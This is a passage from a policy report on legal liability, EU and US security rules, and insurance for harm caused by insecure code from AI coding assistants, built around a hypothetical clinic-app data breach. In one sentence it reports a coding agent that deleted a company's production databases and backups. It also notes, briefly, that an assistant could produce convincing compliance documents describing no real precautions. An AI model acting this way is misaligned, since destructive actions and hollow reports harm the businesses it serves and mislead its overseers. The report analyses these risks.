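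They might not receive much money. The Directive covers material losses, including the cost of restoring data, but personal photographs may have no market value. Compensation for distress depends on national law. Inside Privacy reports that the German bill followed the country's general rules, which mostly limit such compensation to harm to a person, not property. A German patient might therefore recover more for her distress from a clinic under the GDPR than from the vendor under the Directive. The vendor would face much larger claims if the attack had injured someone.

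### Which countries and products the rules cover

Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because it does not apply to companies directly. Reed Smith found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that Slovakia and the Netherlands were close. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany has since finished too, with a law its parliament passed in October.

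Austria is likely to miss the deadline. According to Januschewsky, its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. He builds software with Claude Code and plans to let outside users test his first app in mid-December, so he is in much the same position as the booking firm. He thinks the new liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build software.

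If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Its courts must still interpret existing national law to match the Directive as far as possible, and in some circumstances people can sue the state for the delay.

The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December. (The original start was the day after, but Reed Smith reports that a correction moved it forward.) If the booking firm had launched its app in October, the old law would apply, and lawyers disagree about whether that law covers software that customers use online. A later update could bring the app under the new rules if it was a substantial modification. Adding file storage to a simple calendar might qualify, because it creates a new risk. Vendors and victims could also dispute whether giving an older coding assistant a new model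 is a substantial modification.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped people whose harm falls outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier, without making anyone strictly liable, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Since it would have covered any harm that national law recognises, it might have helped the victims of a leak sue a tool vendor. Without it, they depend on each country's negligence rules. French law, for example, is fairly open to claims for financial loss, while German law is much more restrictive.

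The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The Product Liability Directive already covers defective AI products that injure people or damage their property. The comparison therefore doesn't illustrate the gap very well, which is AI-written code that exposes people's secrets or costs them money.

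### "Users can check for themselves"

A German court has already rejected an argument that tool vendors often make, that users can check AI output for themselves, though the case concerned a different area of law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. Google had made that argument and added that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability*.

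PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the court ruled against Google because the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left the victims with no legal remedy. The patients could make a similar argument about the coding assistant. They never saw the code, so warning the booking firm to check it did nothing to protect them.

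The ruling would help them only by analogy. According to Connor (2026) in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, it was an interim order about false statements, not an award of damages for a defective product, and Google said it would appeal. Google also showed its summaries directly to the public, whereas a coding assistant usually gives its code to a business that decides whether to publish it. This difference matters less when the assistant publishes the app itself.

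## What do secure-by-design rules demand, and do they reach coding assistants?

Secure-by-design rules set out what software makers should do before they release a product, whereas liability law mostly applies after a breach has caused harm. The strictest of these rules, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), applies in full from 11 December 2027. It will make many firms responsible for the security of apps that a coding assistant wrote for them. But it mostly excludes apps that people use only in a browser, and it probably doesn't require assistants to write secure code. The United States has withdrawn its main security requirement for companies that sell software to the federal government, and the United Kingdom relies largely on voluntary guidance.

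### Who should do the work of security

Secure by design is the idea that a product's maker, rather than its users, should do most of the work of keeping it safe. A maker can correct a setting once for every customer. Otherwise, each customer has to know about the risk, find the setting and change it, and many never will.

Secure defaults follow from the same idea. If the database in the clinic example had refused every request until someone granted access, the missing rule would have been harmless. It would also have been obvious, because patients would have seen an empty calendar.

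Secure-by-design rules can apply to a coding assistant or to the software it writes. Rules for the assistant might require its vendor to protect it from attackers, such as the one who planted tampered extensions in Cursor's marketplace, or to make it write safer code. Rules for the finished software apply to the company that sells it, usually the deployer, whatever tool it used.

### American policy since 2023

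In March 2023, President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for shifting liability onto companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software", as quoted in Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*. According to Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*, the White House wanted a law that would set higher standards of care for software in certain high-risk uses and stop software makers from using contracts to pass liability to end users. The law would also have included a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow a stated standard. The strategy opposed holding open-source developers responsible when a company built their work into a commercial product.

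Such a law might have overridden the liability caps and indemnities in coding-assistant contracts. The booking firm would still have had to show that it was an end user, even though it used the assistant to build its own product. Congress did not pass the law. The White House plan for carrying out the strategy began with a legal symposium on how software liability might work.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, tried a voluntary approach. In May 2024, 68 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, and more than 250 had signed by early 2025. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (asking for proof of identity besides a password), fewer default passwords, and a measurable reduction in at least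 one class of vulnerability.

Each company chose how to measure its own progress, and the pledge included no outside audit. Several companies published updates, but these covered different products and measures, so they don't show how much the pledge improved security. The goals applied to the companies' own products, so a vendor could meet all seven for its coding assistant while the assistant kept writing cross-site scripting flaws into customers' apps.

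The government had more leverage as a buyer. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software suppliers that they followed certain secure development practices from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. The White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

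OMB cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026, calling it "unproven and burdensome". Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the statement especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. A supplier with a mature security programme would already have most of the evidence it needed.

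Agencies now set their own requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that they may still use the old attestation form and may ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules. NIST's framework remains available as guidance.

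The current national strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on 6 March 2026, drops the 2023 plan to shift liability towards software developers (Mayer Brown, 2026). Its section "Promote Common Sense Regulation" warns against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist" and promises to cut compliance burdens and "address liability". The strategy does not explain whose liability it means, but the phrase appears beside a promise to reduce burdens on business, so it probably refers to protecting companies rather than giving victims new rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the strategy leaves most details to later orders and agency decisions.

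### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, points out in *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* that the requirements are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. So if the Act covers the booking app, the booking firm is its manufacturer, even if nobody at the firm has read any of its code.

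Under the essential requirements in Annex I to the Act, the manufacturer must assess the risks and give the product an appropriate level of security. It must release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect it against unauthorised access, and ship it with a secure default configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to a different configuration for a tailor-made product, according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. That exception would not help the booking firm, because all its clinics subscribe to the same app.

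The European Commission approved guidance on the Act in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow it. Under the guidance, a manufacturer cannot use its own costs or commercial strategy to decide how much risk is acceptable, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. If it cannot reduce a risk enough by other means, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. The booking firm, for example, might have to stop storing symptom diaries until it could protect them.

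The duties continue after release. The manufacturer must keep a record of the product's components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities promptly and supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Running the same tests every year is not enough if attackers have found new methods. A firm that relies on a coding assistant may find these duties harder to meet than those that apply at launch, since it has to maintain code it may not understand.

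Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of either and a fuller report within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties cover products that were already on sale, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. They continue after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

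A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not from the Act's other fines. The Act does not compensate victims, although a manufacturer's breach of it can help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

In most cases, no outsider checks the product before it goes on sale. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* gives an ordinary shopping app as an example of software whose maker can certify it alone, and the booking app would probably belong in the same category. Kemper warns that a firm could ask its coding assistant to write the risk assessment and technical documents too. These documents might look convincing without describing any real precautions. An authority investigating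 the booking app could discover this by testing the app, but perhaps only after the breach.

The July guidance did not change the Act's dates, but some of the technical standards are running late. Once the EU officially cites a standard, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a draft amendment in July moved the deadline for the two core standards, on secure development and handling vulnerabilities, to 31 October 2026. Others are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

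### Installed apps and browser apps

Whether the Act covers a piece of software depends largely on where it runs. An app that patients download to their phones is covered, but one they use only through a browser generally is not, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Browser extensions are covered because they run on the user's device. The Commission's March draft had referred to software that customers download or access remotely, but the final guidance excludes most software that customers only access remotely.

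If the booking firm offers a phone app, the Act also covers the remote systems the app depends on, as long as the firm designed them or had someone design them for it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* says it doesn't matter who operates them. The app's database setup, including the missing access rule, would therefore probably count as part of the product, even on rented servers. A general database service that another company designed would not count.

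If the firm offers only a website, the same missing rule probably falls outside the Act. This is a large gap, because many apps built with tools such as Lovable run in a browser, including many of those in which researchers found exposed data. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, sets security duties for online software services, but generally only for providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. Neither law would cover a small booking firm with a browser app, though the GDPR would still require it to protect the records.

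The Act covers a hobbyist's app if the hobbyist supplies it commercially. Someone who publishes a free, open-source app has no duties under the Act, and a donation link does not normally change that. If they charge even a small price for a phone app, they become a manufacturer with the same basic duties as a software company. A free app can also be commercial, for instance if users must provide personal data that the developer uses for advertising.

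Apps released before 11 December 2027 have to meet the full requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, and then mainly for the parts affected. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds an unforeseen way for outsiders to reach the system. A coding assistant could make such a change while carrying out a vague request, and the company using it might not realise that the law now treated the app as a new product.

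### Does the Act require assistants to write secure code?

The test of where software runs also applies to coding assistants. Claude Code and Cursor are covered because users install them, while an assistant that people use only on a website generally is not. Since Anthropic develops both Claude Code and the model it runs on, the model service would probably count as part of the product. If a tool vendor uses another company's model, the model service may fall outside the product, but the vendor still has to consider the risks of depending on it.

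A covered assistant must itself be secure; for example, it must not let a malicious file take over the user's computer. Whether it must also write secure code is less clear. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and the attacker in the clinic example exploited a weakness in the booking app, not in the assistant.

The patients could point out that manufacturers must assess risks in light of a product's intended purpose. Insecure code is an obvious risk of a tool whose purpose is to write software. They could add that a secure default configuration should include a standing instruction to write secure code, like the sentence that helped most of the models in Wu and colleagues' test. No court has decided the point, but the vendor has the better argument on the wording, because the requirements mostly describe the security of the product itself.

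Another argument would treat the generated code as a product the vendor supplies. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses source code to a customer in a text file. The company is responsible for that code, even if the customer has to adapt it before use, but not for the customer's changes. A coding assistant also delivers source code to a paying customer.

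This argument has problems too. A manufacturer markets a product under its own name, but the app carries the booking firm's name, and vendors' terms generally give users the rights to the code. If every answer from an assistant were a separate product, the vendor would need a risk assessment and a declaration of conformity for each one. The same draft's interpretation of product liability law also excludes computer code itself, which would weaken the patients' claim that the generated code is a component under the Product Liability Directive.

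Even the reporting rules may not bring the flaw to the vendor's attention. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains that component. If the assistant's code is part of the manufacturer's own app, the manufacturer has nobody else to tell. The vendor might never hear about the breach and could keep selling an assistant that repeats the mistake.

The EU's AI Act does not clearly fill this gap. Its cybersecurity duty for the most powerful general-purpose models is to protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws fit together.

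### British guidance and AI-written code

The United Kingdom has mandatory security rules for internet-connected consumer devices, but its *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. The code lists 14 principles for software vendors, covering design, the systems used to build software, maintenance and communication with customers. It applies to "software or software services", according to The Stack's *NCSC hits vendors with a 14-strong list of secure software best practices*, so it lacks the EU law's gap for browser apps. SecurityWeek's *New UK Framework Pressures Vendors on SBOMs, Patching and Default MFA* reports that vendors can assess themselves and that officials were developing a certification scheme when the code was launched. A separate voluntary code from January 2025 covers the security of AI systems themselves.

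Official advice about AI-written code used to focus on the people using the tools. In October 2024, the French and German cybersecurity agencies advised companies to analyse the risks before adopting coding assistants and to check the code they produce. But in March 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that vendors must design and train AI coding tools not to introduce vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. In a blog post the same day, the NCSC's Dave Chismon wrote that models should produce safe code "out of the box".

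The table shows which parts of the problem each set of rules or guidance addresses.

| Rules or guidance | Binding? | Security of the assistant itself | Security of apps built with it | Secure code from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | If users install it | If users install them | Probably not |
| CISA pledge | No | If the vendor signed | If the deployer signed | No |
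| UK software code | No | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| NCSC advice of March 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Besides better models, Chismon suggested using AI to review all code, whoever wrote it, and setting fixed rules that limit what a program can do even if it is faulty. Hosting platforms could also add protections. If the clinic app's platform had blocked any app with an unprotected table of personal data, it would have prevented the breach even if the assistant omitted the access rule.

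The NCSC cannot force vendors to follow this advice, but claimants in a negligence case could cite it as evidence of what a careful vendor should have known by 2026. Vendors would reply that a speech and a blog post do not set a legal standard, especially as Chismon was partly describing a future he hoped to see. That reply would be weaker for measures that were already cheap and available, and Chismon urged the industry to start on some of them without waiting five years.

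## Who pays when the loss is insured, and do insurers change how code is written?

If the booking firm had cyber insurance, its insurer would probably pay for much of the breach, up to the policy's limit, even though an AI wrote the code. But most firms of its size don't have cyber insurance. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from other kinds of insurance, though the most widely available exclusions would make little difference to a theft of records. There is some evidence that insurers get their customers to improve their security, but very little evidence that they affect the code AI assistants write.

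### Which policy pays for what

Cyber insurance usually covers a firm's own losses, such as lost income and the cost of recovering data, as well as other people's claims and the cost of regulatory investigations, according to Pain and Romanosky's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026), a report for an association of insurers. In the clinic example, it would pay for investigators, lawyers, letters to the 40,000 patients and the patients' claims over their copied records. Policies usually cover unauthorised access, and the attacker had no permission to read the records, so the breach would probably qualify even if the insurer objected that nobody broke in because the database returned records to anyone who queried it.

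Insurance is less certain to pay when there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes how a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in April 2026. A policy that pays only after a security failure might not cover such an accident.

Technology errors-and-omissions insurance (tech E&O) pays when a customer claims that a seller's product or service failed. It would cover the clinics' claims against the booking firm. Software sellers often buy it with cyber insurance. These policies commonly exclude liability that exists only because the seller promised more than the law requires. If the firm had guaranteed the clinics that no breach would happen, it might have to pay out on that guarantee itself.

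General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, but it also covers some privacy claims. Portal Healthcare Solutions, a company much like the booking firm, kept hospital records online, and two patients found theirs by Googling their own names. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Portal's insurer, Travelers, had to defend it against the patients' lawsuit, because leaving the records open to anyone could count as publishing them. A similar company would be unlikely to win today, because insurers introduced standard exclusions for data breaches in 2014, after Portal had bought its policies.

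Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) pays for claims against a company's leaders. Jones Day (2026) notes that it may cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do. The booking firm's founder might need it if he told investors that experts had tested the app.

| Result of the clinic breach | Policy most likely to pay |
|---|---|
| The firm hires investigators and notifies patients | Cyber |
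| Patients sue the firm over copied records | Cyber |
| Clinics claim that the app was not secure enough | Tech E&O |
| A patient takes the wrong dose because the attacker changed a record | General liability, unless an exclusion applies |
| Investors sue the founder for misleading them | D&O |

Pain and Romanosky report that only 5% to 10% of North American and European businesses with annual revenue below $10 million buy cyber insurance, compared with 60% to 70% of those with revenue above $1 billion. Small and medium-sized companies that buy it recover close to 70% of the cost of an incident on average, according to American, Canadian and British claims data. The clinics may therefore be the patients' best hope of an insured defendant, since they could have policies of their own.

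### False answers on the application

An applicant for cyber insurance usually has to answer questions about its security, and it can lose the policy if an answer is false. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication for remote access, but Travelers alleged that it used it only to protect its firewall. The company soon agreed to rescission, which treats a policy as though it had never existed.

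An earlier dispute was closer to the clinic example. Cottage Health, a group of California hospitals, had left about 32,500 patients' records open to anyone on the internet. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.1 million settlement with the patients, then sued in 2015 to get the money back. It cited a policy exclusion for failing to maintain the security practices the hospitals had described in their application. The court dismissed that suit because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first.

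Suppose the booking firm had relied on the coding assistant's word and told its insurer that it restricted access to medical records. The answer would be honest but false. In California, an insurer can rescind a policy over an important misstatement even if the applicant made it innocently. In the United Kingdom, if the insurer would still have sold a business policy at a higher price, it generally cannot cancel the policy over a merely careless answer, but it can reduce the payment in proportion to the premium shortfall. A firm that cannot read its own code would do better to answer that it does not know, though the insurer might then refuse to cover it.

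### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. Insurers call the resulting uncertainty "silent AI", because they may have to pay for AI-related losses that they never considered when they set the price. They had the same problem with hacking about 20 years ago, and responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Arising Out of AI?*

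Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, issued three optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes some privacy claims. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

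According to Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* gives the exclusion's definition of generative AI, which covers trained systems that create content, "including but not limited to text, images, audio, video, or code".

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, but that figure does not show how many customers each one affects.

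These forms would rarely matter for stolen records, because most general liability policies already exclude data breaches. They would matter more if a patient took the wrong dose. Cyber and tech E&O policies often exclude bodily injury, so the firm could have no insurance for the most serious harm in the clinic example.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* quotes one that removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion applies even when a policyholder fails to identify content that a third party made with AI. A software seller with that exclusion might lose cover for the clinics' claims if a contractor used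 a coding assistant without telling the seller.

Big I found that such exclusions had not yet spread to cyber policies, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that insurers are narrowing the wording of cyber policies this year.

### Does a breach "arise out of" AI?

Read broadly, an exclusion for loss arising out of AI would remove cover for a breach caused by AI-written code. American courts often hold that a loss "arises out of" something if the two have even a loose causal connection. The insurer would argue that the assistant left out the access rule and the attacker used the gap. Since the Verisk definition includes code, the firm could hardly argue that the exclusion applies only to chatbots and fake videos.

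The firm could reply that an ordinary database, not a generative AI system, exposed the records. Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguities in the policyholder's favour. The firm could also argue that its own failure to test the app was a separate cause of the loss.

That second argument succeeded before the California Supreme Court in *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). Partridge had filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it fired at a light touch. While hunting rabbits, he drove off the road, and the gun went off and paralysed a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the court held that the policy covered him because filing the trigger was an independent act of carelessness. The booking firm's case would be weaker because its failure to test the app did harm only through the faulty AI-written code, whereas Partridge's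 gun was dangerous even outside the car.

A literal reading would also exclude a large share of software claims, because so many companies now write some of their code with AI. A court might hesitate to read a tech E&O policy that way, since it would leave a software company paying for very little cover. The insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applied, which could mean proving that an AI wrote the lines in question. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that policyholders may not know which of their tools meet the definition.

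Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no leading case on the AI exclusions. There also doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an insurer refusing to pay for a breach because an AI assistant wrote the code. Many insurance disputes end in private settlements, so some such refusals may have gone unreported.

### Policies that cover AI

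Other insurers promise to cover AI. Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) advertises that its cyber policies have always covered AI risks. CFC is adding wording to its tech E&O policies to confirm that they cover these risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Some AI additions to policies are narrow, however. Pain and Romanosky mention cyber policies that now cover tampering with a firm's AI training data and copyright claims over generative AI, neither of which would help the booking firm.

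A few companies sell dedicated AI liability policies. Leung and colleagues list Armilla, with limits of up to $25 million; Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026; and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with limits of up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they confirmed cover in just over half of the pairings, excluded it in about a fifth, and were unclear in the rest. The comparison relied on insurers' public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so it probably overstates how much cover customers have.

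Many of these products are for companies that run an AI system, such as a chatbot that might give customers false information. The finished booking app may contain no AI, so its owner would need to ask whether the policy covers ordinary software that an AI wrote.

AIUC comes closest to insuring the quality of AI-written code. It combines a security standard, independent audits and insurance whose price depends on how safe the AI system is, according to Fortune (2025). The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, including secure defaults for generated code. Lovable (2026) announced in July that it was the first coding platform to earn certification under it, and Cursor has since earned certification too. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes an outside audit and several thousand test scenarios, some of which checked whether the assistant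 wrote secure code by default. Cursor must repeat the tests at least every quarter to keep the certificate.

A certificate does not mean that most security-sensitive code will be safe. Cursor failed most of Endor Labs' tasks this spring, but certification uses a different test, so both results can be right. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that customers of a certified assistant also get insurance through Lloyd's of London. Neither Lovable's nor Cursor's announcement mentions this insurance, so the booking firm should ask for the policy before relying on it.

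### Do insurers act as private regulators?

Insurers have shaped safety rules before. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still form the basis of many American fire laws, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A cyber insurer could play a similar role by refusing to cover careless firms, requiring precautions or charging safer customers less.

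Insurance could also make policyholders less careful, because someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers try to limit this tendency, called moral hazard, by making policyholders pay the first part of each claim.

Surveys suggest that insurers influence security. Pain and Romanosky cite one by the security company Sophos, in which 76% of companies said they had invested in their defences to apply for cyber insurance. But Sophos sells such defences, and a survey can't show whether the spending prevented breaches.

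Studies of how insurers choose customers and set prices are less encouraging. In 2019, Romanosky and three colleagues analysed cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators, including the questionnaires and pricing formulas. The questionnaires had fairly few questions about technology, and some insurers had based their prices on what competitors charged.

A 2025 study by Dingchen Ning, which Pain and Romanosky summarise, examined American policies sold between 2019 and 2022, using data from one of the largest insurance brokers. Ning combined the broker's data with records of cyber incidents and with security scores that outside companies produce by scanning a firm's systems. Riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance. For 2021 and 2022, Ning could also compare firms that intended to apply with those that obtained cover. Firms' own answers about their security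 helped predict which of them obtained it, but the outside scores did not. Nor did those scores have a meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers mostly controlled their risk by limiting how much cover they sold.

Ning found no evidence of moral hazard, since firms did not become riskier after buying insurance. The study covers one broker's customers, and smaller insurers may not have had access to the scores. Even so, it suggests that a firm with better security than its questionnaire showed would have gained little financially from it. Pain and Romanosky add that saving $10,000 on a policy is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

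Insurers also influence how companies respond to a breach, sometimes for the worse. For a 2023 study, Daniel Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 experts about how companies respond to attacks. They found that insurers sent work to a small number of investigation firms, pushed down the firms' fees and appointed lawyers to direct them. The lawyers often advised investigators not to write formal reports, because these could help people suing the company. If that happened after the clinic breach, there might be no record of what the coding assistant had done wrong, and the tool vendor would learn nothing from the case.

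None of these studies measured the use of coding assistants. CloudApper, which sells a platform for managing AI-assisted development, claims insurers now ask applicants about AI coding tools, but doesn't name any. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Security Risks Challenge Cyber Insurers* says the usual questionnaires do not yet capture how companies build AI systems. No insurer appears to publish a price that depends on which coding assistant a customer uses or whether a person reviews the code.

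Insurers could do more even without understanding how coding assistants work. Some already scan customers' systems from outside and warn them about known vulnerabilities. With the booking firm's permission, an insurer could try to read the patient table using the app's public key. If the attempt succeeded, the insurer could refuse to cover the firm until it fixed the access rule.

### The same flaw in many apps

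Insurance works best when losses are independent, because an insurer with enough customers can then predict its total costs fairly well. Coding assistants make those costs harder to predict, since one assistant can write the same flaw into many customers' software. AWS warns that coding agents can default to overly broad permissions and copy a faulty pattern across many projects before anyone notices.

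A hypothetical insurer covers 1,000 app makers, each with a 1% chance of a breach per year, and the average claim is $200,000. It expects 10 claims a year, costing $2 million in total. If the breaches are independent, it should receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year out of 500.

Now suppose that 300 of the firms have the same flaw because they used the same assistant, and that each year there is a one-in-30 chance that an attacker exploits it in all of them at once. If there are no other breaches, the insurer still averages 10 claims a year, but it receives none in most years and 300 in a year with an attack, when it owes $60 million. It would need far more money in reserve, and the cost of holding that money would raise premiums.

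According to Leung and colleagues, AI has created one truly new insurance problem, which is that many businesses depend on a few AI models. They found no public product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses when one model fails. Insurers can limit these losses by selling smaller policies, as Ning found they already do, but a smaller policy would cover less of the harm to 40,000 patients.

The correlation may be weaker than in the example, because assistants write different code for each customer and an attacker can't always reuse the same method. An insurer could also spread its risk by insuring firms that use different assistants. But that would help less with missing access rules, because all six models in Wu and colleagues' test were bad at access control.

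### Recovering the money from the vendor

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. In 2015, Travelers sued a web design company to recover about $154,000 it had paid after a breach of a Colorado bank's website. The clinics' insurers could make a similar claim against the booking firm, which built the app.

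The booking firm's insurer would have much more trouble recovering money from the tool vendor. The insurer would have no stronger rights than the firm, so the liability cap in the vendor's contract would apply to it too, and suing would rarely be worth the cost.

An insurer that takes over a patient's claim is in a better position, because the patient never agreed to the cap. The European Union's Product Liability Directive allows such claims. A health insurer that paid to treat a patient for a wrong dose could therefore sue the vendor if the coding assistant was defective, but it could not sue over an ordinary data leak.

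The vendor's own insurer could ask for safer code directly, as AIUC does through its standard. But as long as contracts shield the vendor from most claims, it has little liability to insure and could refuse a demanding insurer's conditions without losing much.

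## Where does economic theory say the liability should fall?

Economic theory favours putting the cost of a breach on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. For a flaw that a coding assistant repeats in many apps, that is usually the company that trains the model, because one improvement reaches every customer. For a risk that depends on what a particular app is for, it is usually the deployer. If only one of them is liable, the other will therefore tend to skip some cheap precautions. The case for extending liability beyond the deployer is strongest when the deployer cannot afford to pay for the harm.

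To keep the examples simple, the tool vendor in them also trains the model.

### Weighing the cost of care

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. Judge Learned Hand set out this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The case arose in January 1944, when a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man responsible for looking after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner was negligent, Hand weighed the burden of keeping someone aboard against the probability that the barge would break away multiplied by the loss if it did.

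Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. If a $100 check cuts the yearly chance of a $50,000 breach from 3% to 2%, it saves $500 a year on average, and a firm that skips it is negligent by this test. A court needs such numbers to apply the test, but the vendor of a coding assistant holds most of them.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should be fair and should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. A court can minimise that sum by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, which leaves that party, rather than the court, to decide which precautions are worth buying. The Biden administration reasoned similarly in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which placed responsibility on "the stakeholders most capable of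 taking action to prevent bad outcomes" (quoted in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*).

It is not obvious who that is in the clinic example. The vendor can measure how often its model leaves out access rules and retrain it, but may not know that one customer is building an app for clinics. The booking firm knows what the app is for but can't retrain the model.

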